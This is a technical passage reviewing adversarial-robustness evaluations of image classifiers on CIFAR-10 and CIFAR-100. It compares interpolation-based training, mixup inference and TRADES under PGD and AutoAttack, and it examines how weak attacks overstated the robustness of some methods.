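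Wang and Zhang noticed that adversarially trained networks have small gradients. They hypothesised that small gradients make a network robust, because gradient-based attacks are likely to fail on such a network however many steps they take. But these attacks would also be likely to fail on a network that merely masks its gradients.

In their tests, the network scored 43.4% under PGD-20 with hard labels, 53.3% with uniform smoothing and 55.3% with the adversarial labels. Clean accuracy rose by about a point. A ten-point gain from labels alone looks suspicious, given that smoothing added less than one point under AutoAttack in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, although the smoothing there was somewhat weaker.

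Their best network also used a training budget of 4/255, half the test budget. It scored 60.7% under 100 steps of margin-loss PGD, while the same method trained at 8/255 scored 53.8%. It would be surprising if training against smaller perturbations really gave more protection against larger ones.

Adversarial interpolation training, which Zhang and Xu proposed in 2020, also changes both the training images and their labels. It perturbs the images with an adversarial form of interpolation and softens the labels.

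### Reported accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy

The next table gives Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, as accuracies in percent. They tested two bilateral networks, the one trained with a budget of 4/255 and a variant labelled R-MOSA-LA-4. The table also includes the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

| Network | Clean | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square | AutoAttack |
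|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Bilateral | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Bilateral, variant | 92.80 | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

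In the reported figures, the four networks with softened labels are 12 to 22 points more robust than the adversarially trained one, but under AutoAttack they are 7 to 17 points less robust. Their clean accuracy is 3 to 6 points higher, so they trade robustness for clean accuracy, although the reported figures suggested they improved both. Adversarial training with a smaller budget might give a similar balance, but these tests don't include a network trained that way.

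The size of each drop depends partly on the strength of the attack used for the reported figure. For the main bilateral network, 66.9% is the PGD-20 result. Wang and Zhang also got 59.3% with 1,000 steps of margin-loss PGD, so AutoAttack lowered their strictest estimate by about 32 points rather than 40. For feature scattering, 60.6% was already the lowest figure in the original white-box tests on CIFAR-10, and the drop is 24 points.

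Zhang and Wang used transfer attacks to check their feature scattering network for gradient masking. It classified at least 79.8% of the transferred examples correctly, which they took as confirmation that training had found a sound solution. Lamb and colleagues relied on a similar check for IAT. A network can evidently pass this check while its robust accuracy is overstated by more than 20 points. The robust accuracy of AVmixup combined with feature scattering may also be overstated, since Lee and colleagues tested it with PGD and a margin loss but not with AutoAttack.

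Comparing Square Attack with Auto-PGD on cross-entropy would have been a better check. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should be weaker, as it is on the adversarially trained network. On three of the four networks with softened labels, it is stronger by about 3 to 5 points. The comparison would have shown that something was wrong, but not how much, because Square Attack alone still leaves these networks with 59% to 67% accuracy.

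### Loss, step size and target class

Changing one part of PGD at a time helps show why it misses so many adversarial examples. Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD on each network with several losses and step sizes, always with 100 steps and five restarts. The usual step size is 2/255. A step of 16/255 crosses the whole range the budget allows, so each pixel jumps from one edge of that range to the other.

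| Network | Cross-entropy, step 2 | Cross-entropy, step 16 | Margin, step 2 | Margin, step 16 | Logits ratio, step 2 | Logits ratio, step 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.42 | 62.52 | 66.61 | 57.87 | 56.77 | 46.72 |
| Feature scattering | 66.79 | 57.31 | 55.30 | 48.59 | 54.73 | 46.57 |
| Bilateral | 69.10 | 61.03 | 65.86 | 56.71 | 49.01 | 35.15 |
| Bilateral, variant | 60.61 | 54.96 | 58.42 | 52.56 | 53.79 | 38.23 |
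| Adversarial training | 44.83 | 46.46 | 45.82 | 47.47 | 46.30 | 48.13 |

On the adversarially trained network, neither choice matters much, and large steps make the attack slightly weaker. On the other four, large steps lower accuracy by 6 to 16 points. Croce and Hein suggest that such defences reshape the loss so that following the gradient in small steps works badly, and that PGD with huge steps succeeds because it behaves like an informed random search. Fu and colleagues' network with label smoothing alone was also vulnerable to large steps.

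The choice of loss matters about as much. AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio loss works best on all four networks trained with softened labels. It doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so the small gaps between logits that these labels produce don't make it less effective, as they do cross-entropy.

Scale can't be the whole explanation, though. Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change the sign of the margin loss's gradient either, and PGD uses only the sign. Yet on the adversarial interpolation network with small steps, the ratio lowers accuracy almost ten points further than the margin loss does. The ratio's denominator, the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, is a likely reason. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1, and compare two perturbations:

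| Perturbed scores of the nine wrong classes | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.7 | 2.04 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| One at 0.7, eight at 0 | 1.54 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The attacker wants a high value in each column. Cross-entropy is higher for the first perturbation, which makes the network uncertain about every class. The margin loss is the same for both. The ratio is higher for the second, in which one wrong class scores well above the other wrong classes and may soon overtake the correct one.

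A targeted attack fixes the wrong class in advance. Suppose "dog" scores 1.0 below "cat" on a cat picture and no allowed perturbation can close more than 0.9 of that gap, while "truck" scores 1.3 below and a perturbation could close 1.5. An untargeted attack is likely to start with "dog", because it is closer, and may never switch to "truck". An attack aimed at "truck" succeeds. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's nine target classes cover every wrong class, so it doesn't depend on which one starts closest.

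Croce and Hein compared the two approaches directly, with five random restarts for each untargeted attack and nine target classes for each targeted one:

| Network | Auto-PGD, untargeted | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB, untargeted | FAB, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 49.40% | 37.54% | 40.36% | 38.99% |
| Feature scattering | 48.96% | 37.29% | 40.84% | 38.48% |
| Bilateral | 36.58% | 29.73% | 31.82% | 29.10% |
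| Bilateral, variant | 40.33% | 33.61% | 33.51% | 31.19% |
| Adversarial training | 46.03% | 44.28% | 45.41% | 44.75% |

Both versions of Auto-PGD here use the logits ratio. Switching from the untargeted to the targeted version lowers the accuracy of the adversarial interpolation network by 11.9 points and that of the adversarially trained network by only 1.8. The targeted version's nine runs take more computation than the untargeted version's five, but the 1.8-point drop suggests that the extra computation isn't the main reason for the larger drop.

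Targeting helps FAB much less. FAB estimates the boundary with each wrong class and moves towards the nearest one, so even its untargeted version compares all the classes at every step. This fits the view that these networks have many adversarial examples within the budget and that PGD on an untargeted loss is bad at finding them.

A large gap between untargeted and targeted attacks doesn't prove that softened labels are responsible. A network trained with MMA, which tries to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary, lost 8.5 points in the same comparison.

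### What a fixed attack leaves open

An AutoAttack score is still only an upper bound on robustness, and sometimes a loose one. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the network's output jump abruptly. The full AutoAttack ensemble reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, and Square Attack alone, with the standard 5,000 queries, reduced it to 20.44%. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so the standard test probably overestimated this network's robustness by about ten points.

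A defence can score far below its reported accuracy and still have some effect. AutoAttack failed on more than a third of the test images for feature scattering, while PGD fools an ordinary network on practically every image. Some defences in the same tests did lose all their measured robustness. One network with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4% scored 0.00%, although Auto-PGD on cross-entropy alone had left it at 89.48%. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to reduce every defence to zero accuracy. They allow that some versions of the ideas they attacked may improve robustness, but say that anyone who claims this needs a strong adaptive evaluation to support it.

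These scores also can't show which part of a method failed. The feature scattering network differs from the adversarially trained one in its perturbations, labels, architecture and training length. Finding out whether feature scattering itself helps would require testing a hard-label version of the same network under the same attack. The bilateral experiments included hard-label networks, but AutoAttack didn't exist at the time.

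Randomized networks are also difficult to evaluate with a fixed test, because their outputs and gradients change each time they process the same image. Croce and Hein therefore had to modify AutoAttack for such networks, and averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD.

### Mixup inference

Mixup inference is a randomised defence. Pang and colleagues apply it to a network already trained with mixup or IAT, without changing its weights. At test time, they blend the input with randomly chosen clean images, run the network on each blend, and average the predictions.

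In the version they found more robust, the clean images come from any class except the one the network predicts for the input. Suppose an attack makes the network classify a cat picture as a dog. With 60% of the weight on the input, a perturbation of 8 levels shrinks to 4.8, and none of the added images is a dog, so they don't contribute to the wrong answer. For an unattacked cat picture, an ideally linear network would give "cat" an average of 0.6 and each other class about 0.04, so it would still predict "cat" by a wide margin.

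Pang and colleagues first tested it against attackers who don't know about the blending and run PGD on the bare network. These are their results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-50:

| Training | Test-time processing | Clean | PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | None | 93.8% | 3.1% |
| Mixup | Mixup inference | 83.9% | 18.3% |
| IAT | None | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| IAT | Random rotation | 83.4% | 55.9% |
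| IAT | Mixup inference | 84.2% | 63.3% |

The IAT network appears to gain 20.8 points of robust accuracy and lose 5.5 points of clean accuracy, but randomly rotating the image gains 13.4 points of robust accuracy on its own. PGD fits its perturbation closely to the image and network it attacks, so almost any later change to the image weakens the perturbation. An attacker who knows about the change can allow for it.

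Pang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which left the IAT network with mixup inference at roughly 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious that knowing the defence helped the attacker so little. They read the code and found that the attack generated a separate perturbation for each of several blends and then averaged the perturbations. If one perturbation raises a pixel by 8 levels and another lowers it by 8, their average leaves the pixel unchanged.

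They instead treated the blending as part of the network. At each of 50 PGD steps, their attack drew new images to blend, computed the gradient through the whole averaged prediction, and made one update to a single perturbation. The attack lowered the defended network's accuracy to 43.9%, about the same as the IAT network's 42.5% without the defence. They expected more steps or repetitions to lower it further.

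Mixup inference added almost no robustness against an attacker who knew about it. The accuracy that remained under attack came from IAT. The 42.5% figure may be too high, because it was measured with PGD and IAT networks have done worse under AutoAttack.

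## Methods retrained and compared under one protocol

Retraining several methods on the same architectures removes some of the differences between the published networks that Croce and Hein attacked. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generalist++* for plain adversarial training, the half-half loss, TRADES with a weight of 1, and IAT. The half-half loss raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. IAT had lower clean accuracy and robustness than the half-half loss on every network, which contradicts the original IAT results.

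### Setup and results

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and a wide 32-layer network, WRN-32-10, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using each method's public code. They trained for 120 epochs with ten-step PGD and a budget of 8/255. Weight decay was 0.0035 for ResNet-18 and 0.0007 for WRN-32-10. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the last column is the drop from PGD-20 to AutoAttack.

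| Data and network | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 84.32 | 48.29 | 44.37 | 3.92 |
| | Half-half | 87.34 | 44.51 | 40.06 | 4.45 |
| | TRADES, weight 1 | 87.88 | 45.58 | 40.32 | 5.26 |
| | IAT | 83.70 | 40.83 | 35.13 | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | Adversarial | 87.32 | 49.01 | 46.11 | 2.90 |
| | Half-half | 89.27 | 48.95 | 44.81 | 4.14 |
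| | TRADES, weight 1 | 87.20 | 51.33 | 49.81 | 1.52 |
| | IAT | 88.04 | 48.85 | 42.23 | 6.62 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 60.10 | 28.22 | 23.87 | 4.35 |
| | Half-half | 60.87 | 22.64 | 19.17 | 3.47 |
| | TRADES, weight 1 | 60.18 | 28.93 | 23.22 | 5.71 |
| | IAT | 57.04 | 21.40 | 15.50 | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | Adversarial | 57.74 | 29.07 | 25.64 | 3.43 |
| | Half-half | 63.75 | 26.11 | 22.98 | 3.13 |
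| | TRADES, weight 1 | 61.47 | 24.35 | 21.63 | 2.72 |
| | IAT | 63.21 | 23.16 | 18.89 | 4.27 |

IAT has the largest drop from PGD-20 to AutoAttack of the four methods in every setting, so PGD-20 overstates its robustness the most. On CIFAR-10 with the wide network, IAT is within 0.2 points of plain adversarial training under PGD-20 but 3.9 points behind under AutoAttack.

Adding clean images to the batch on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by two to three points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.3 to 4.3 points. The earlier, less controlled comparison between the networks of Mądry and colleagues and those of Lamb and colleagues had suggested almost no effect.

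### What mixup added to the half-half loss

Lamb and colleagues included clean images in their baseline, so the matching comparison here is between IAT and the half-half loss. These are the changes in percentage points when mixup is added:

| Data and network | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −3.64 | −3.68 | −4.93 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | −1.23 | −0.10 | −2.58 |
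| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | −3.83 | −1.24 | −3.67 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | −0.54 | −2.95 | −4.09 |

The two studies roughly agree on robustness. Lamb and colleagues found that mixup lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.8 points under AutoAttack, between the drops of 2.6 and 4.9 points measured here. Both studies also found a near-tie under PGD-20 on a wide network.

The main disagreement is about clean accuracy, where Lamb and colleagues reported gains of 4.0 and 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, whereas Wang and colleagues' figures show losses of 3.6 and 1.2. The attack used for evaluation can't explain this difference, because clean accuracy is measured without one.

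### Clean accuracy gained per robust point lost

Dividing the gain in clean accuracy by the loss in accuracy under AutoAttack shows roughly how much clean accuracy a method gains for each point of robust accuracy lost. Both changes are relative to plain adversarial training on the same data and network.

| Data and network | Training | Clean change | AutoAttack change | Clean points gained per robust point lost |
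|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Half-half | +3.02 | −4.31 | 0.70 |
| | TRADES, weight 1 | +3.56 | −4.05 | 0.88 |
| | IAT | −0.62 | −9.24 | Lost both |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | Half-half | +1.95 | −1.30 | 1.50 |
| | TRADES, weight 1 | −0.12 | +3.70 | Gained robustness |
| | IAT | +0.72 | −3.88 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Half-half | +0.77 | −4.70 | 0.16 |
| | TRADES, weight 1 | +0.08 | −0.65 | 0.12 |
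| | IAT | −3.06 | −8.37 | Lost both |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | Half-half | +6.01 | −2.66 | 2.26 |
| | TRADES, weight 1 | +3.73 | −4.01 | 0.93 |
| | IAT | +5.47 | −6.75 | 0.81 |

IAT always gained less than one point of clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy lost, whereas the half-half loss gained at least one on both wide networks. However, the plain wide network on CIFAR-100 has lower clean accuracy than the much smaller ResNet-18, which suggests that it trained badly. The clean accuracy gains measured against it, 6.0 points for the half-half loss and 5.5 for IAT, are therefore probably inflated.

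These ratios are also unstable when the differences are small. Wang and colleagues report standard deviations below 0.5 points, so IAT's clean gain of 0.72 points on CIFAR-10 may be mostly noise.

Whether a given rate is acceptable depends on the use. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks methods by the average of clean and AutoAttack accuracy, which improves whenever the rate is above 1. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, also report the harmonic mean, $2CR/(C+R)$ for clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$. For small changes, this improves only if the rate is above $(C/R)^2$, which is about 3.6 at 87.32% clean and 46.11% robust accuracy. On both wide networks, the half-half loss raises the ordinary average but lowers the harmonic mean.

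The rate also depends on how much robustness a network has already lost. In *Generalist*, the predecessor of *Generalist++*, Wang and Wang (2023) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several TRADES weights. Lowering the weight from 6 to 1 raised clean accuracy from 83.91% to 87.88% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.20% to 40.32%, a rate of 0.50 clean points gained per robust point lost. Another TRADES network reached 89.91% on clean images but only 30.20% under Auto-PGD. Its AutoAttack accuracy should be no higher than that, so the last two points of clean accuracy came with a loss of at least ten points of robust accuracy.

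### Which attacks lower IAT's accuracy

Wang and Wang also list the result of each attack in AutoAttack. These are the accuracies in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Adversarial | Half-half | IAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 48.29 | 44.51 | 40.83 |
| PGD-100 | 48.12 | 44.53 | 40.87 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 47.47 | 40.58 | 37.56 |
| Auto-PGD, logits ratio, untargeted | 48.57 | 42.55 | 37.95 |
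| Auto-PGD, logits ratio, targeted | 45.14 | 40.20 | 35.13 |
| FAB, targeted | 46.17 | 44.56 | 36.06 |
| Square | 54.21 | 50.76 | 49.30 |
| AutoAttack | 44.37 | 40.06 | 35.13 |

Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 changed almost nothing. Auto-PGD on the same cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy by 3.3 points for IAT and 3.9 for the half-half loss, but only 0.8 for plain adversarial training. Models trained with clean images in the batch are therefore more sensitive to the attack's step sizes, with or without mixup.

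Switching the attack from cross-entropy to the targeted loss lowered IAT's accuracy by another 2.4 points, about the same as for plain adversarial training. This network therefore shows little sign that mixup's soft labels make cross-entropy an unusually bad loss for the attacker. There is more sign of this on the wide network, where the same switch lowered accuracy by 3.9 points for IAT, 2.5 for plain adversarial training and 1.1 for the half-half loss.

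Square Attack was weaker than every gradient attack on all three networks, as one would expect without severe gradient masking.

### Other perturbations

IAT looks better on the wide CIFAR-10 network when the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) to 128/255. It scored 59.66% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.97% for plain adversarial training, 55.46% for the half-half loss and 56.70% for TRADES. All four methods were trained only on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations.

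One possible reason is that this $\ell_2$ budget is fairly small. It allows perturbations of length up to 0.50, while the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget allows lengths up to 1.74. Spread evenly over the image, a length of 0.50 changes each value by about 2.3/255, and Lamb and colleagues had found IAT ahead of adversarial training at $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. But an $\ell_2$ attack can also concentrate its changes on a few pixels, so this budget isn't equivalent to a small $\ell_\infty$ budget.

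The advantage doesn't carry over to the other networks. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, IAT scored 51.39% under the $\ell_2$ attack, while plain training scored 56.99%. On CIFAR-100, IAT was 1.9 points ahead with ResNet-18 and 0.2 behind with the wide network.

The pattern is similar for corrupted images, whose distortions aren't chosen to fool the network. Wang and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR images with severe blur, noise and other distortions. On the wide network, IAT scored 77.39% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 47.67% on corrupted CIFAR-100, compared with 74.83% and 42.10% for plain training. With ResNet-18, IAT scored 2.6 points lower than plain training on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.8 points higher on corrupted CIFAR-100. Mixup may still be useful for a large network that mainly has to handle distorted images.

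### Why the clean accuracies disagree

Several differences in training could explain why IAT gained clean accuracy in the original experiments and lost it here, but neither group tested them one at a time.

Lamb and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and Wang and colleagues for 120. Mixup makes the training set harder to fit, so it may need the longer run. Lamb and colleagues started the learning rate at 0.1 on both networks. Wang and colleagues started it at 0.01 on ResNet-18, at least for the adversarially trained part of their own method.

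The weight decay for ResNet-18 is five times that for the wide network. Strong weight decay and mixup both limit how closely a network fits its training data, and together they may limit it too much. Consistent with this, IAT's clean accuracy falls further below that of the half-half loss on ResNet-18 (3.6 and 3.8 points) than on the wide network (1.2 and 0.5). But ResNet-18 is also much smaller, which could produce the same pattern. Weight decay is still a serious candidate explanation, because Pang and colleagues found robust accuracy very sensitive to it.

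Wang and Wang chose the checkpoint with the best balance of clean and PGD-20 accuracy on the test set. Like early stopping, selecting partly for PGD-20 accuracy can lead to a checkpoint with lower clean accuracy than the final one. Many of their baseline results reappear unchanged in *Generalist++*.

The original comparison used a half-half baseline, which adds clean images to adversarial training and is less robust than plain adversarial training. On ResNet-18, IAT is 9.2 points less robust than plain adversarial training. Adding clean images accounts for 4.3 of those points, and adding mixup accounts for the other 4.9. The difference in baselines explains why IAT looks so much less robust here than in the original comparison, but not the loss of clean accuracy.

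I think the schedule and weight decay matter more than the other two, since both can directly prevent mixup from fitting well. Training the half-half loss and IAT at two weight decays and two schedule lengths would test this with eight runs per architecture.

### Incentives and errors in the tables

Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, Generalist. It trains one copy of a network on clean images and another on adversarial images, keeps a running average of their weights, and periodically restarts both copies from that average. With WRN-32-10, Generalist reached 91.03% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 52.91% under AutoAttack, better than all four methods in the table on both measures. They tuned its settings on CIFAR-10 and had little reason to tune IAT as carefully.

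Weight averaging also gives Generalist an advantage unrelated to separating the two tasks. Wang and Liu list plain adversarial training with averaged weights at 87.66% clean accuracy and 52.65% AutoAttack accuracy on a slightly deeper wide network. Generalist's lead in robustness may therefore come mostly from averaging, although its clean accuracy is still more than three points above this baseline.

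Some of the printed numbers are doubtful:

- With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, IAT has 55.76% accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD-20 but 28.73% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 57.04%, so PGD would have fooled the network on almost no images, while the other three methods scored between 29% and 34%. The 55.76% is probably a misprint.
- On the same data and network, Wang and Wang give plain adversarial training 21.98% under targeted Auto-PGD and 23.87% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes targeted Auto-PGD, so it should not leave more images correctly classified. If 21.98% is right, IAT's loss of robustness shrinks from 8.4 points to 6.5 or less.
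- IAT's clean accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is 84.60% in the 2023 paper and 83.70% in the 2025 one, although its PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracies are identical to two decimal places. A newly trained network would hardly match both. With the older figure, IAT gains 0.3 clean points over plain training instead of losing 0.6.

None of these errors is large enough to put IAT ahead of the half-half loss. In the 2023 paper, IAT reaches 87.93% clean and 43.80% AutoAttack accuracy on the wide CIFAR-10 network, still below the half-half loss on both.

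### Agreement with other retrained networks

The two Generalist papers share authors and many results, so they aren't independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues' tests of guided interpolation, described earlier, are independent and used the same two architectures. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' IAT network came within 1.3 points of Wang and colleagues' under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was seven points higher and close to the original result. The low clean accuracy in *Generalist++* therefore seems to come from that paper's training setup.

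With IAT, Chen and colleagues' ResNet-18 gained 8.9 points of clean accuracy over their own plain baseline and lost 10.8 points of robust accuracy, or 0.82 clean points gained per robust point lost. Their wide network gained 9.1 and lost 39.5, a ratio of 0.23. Both groups found that IAT reduced robust accuracy by more than it raised clean accuracy, though they disagree about its clean accuracy.

The AutoAttack accuracy of plain adversarial training varies widely between papers. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it is 44.37% in *Generalist++*, 46.74% in Wang and Liu's tests, and 48.93% in a table in Liu and Ojha's *RegMix* (2025). On wide 34-layer networks, *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports 46.26%, while Pang and colleagues got 52.19%. These gaps of five to six points are larger than the 1.3-point drop from the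 half-half loss on the wide CIFAR-10 network, so comparing two methods using scores from different papers can easily reverse their order.

AVmixup is missing from the Generalist comparisons. Wang and Liu tested a related idea, which also uses points between an image and its adversarial example but leaves the labels hard. For a clean image $x$ and its adversarial example $x'$, they take the midpoint $\tilde x$ and add a penalty proportional to

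$$\big\|\big(z(\tilde x)-z(x)\big)-\big(z(x')-z(\tilde x)\big)\big\|_2^2$$

where $z$ is the network's list of class scores. If the score for "cat" is 4 on the clean picture and 1 on the adversarial one, the penalty pulls the midpoint's score towards 2.5.

Averaged over three runs with ResNet-18, the penalty changed plain adversarial training as follows:

| Data | Clean, without | Clean, with | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
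|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.92% | 83.20% | 46.74% | 48.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.56% | 58.22% | 25.02% | 24.88% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 46.32% | 47.68% | 17.07% | 17.77% |

The gains in clean accuracy are far smaller than the 6 to 14 points that Lee and colleagues reported for AVmixup on these datasets, but AutoAttack accuracy hardly drops. The penalty made hardly any difference with TRADES on CIFAR-10, where it raised clean accuracy by 0.35 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.15.
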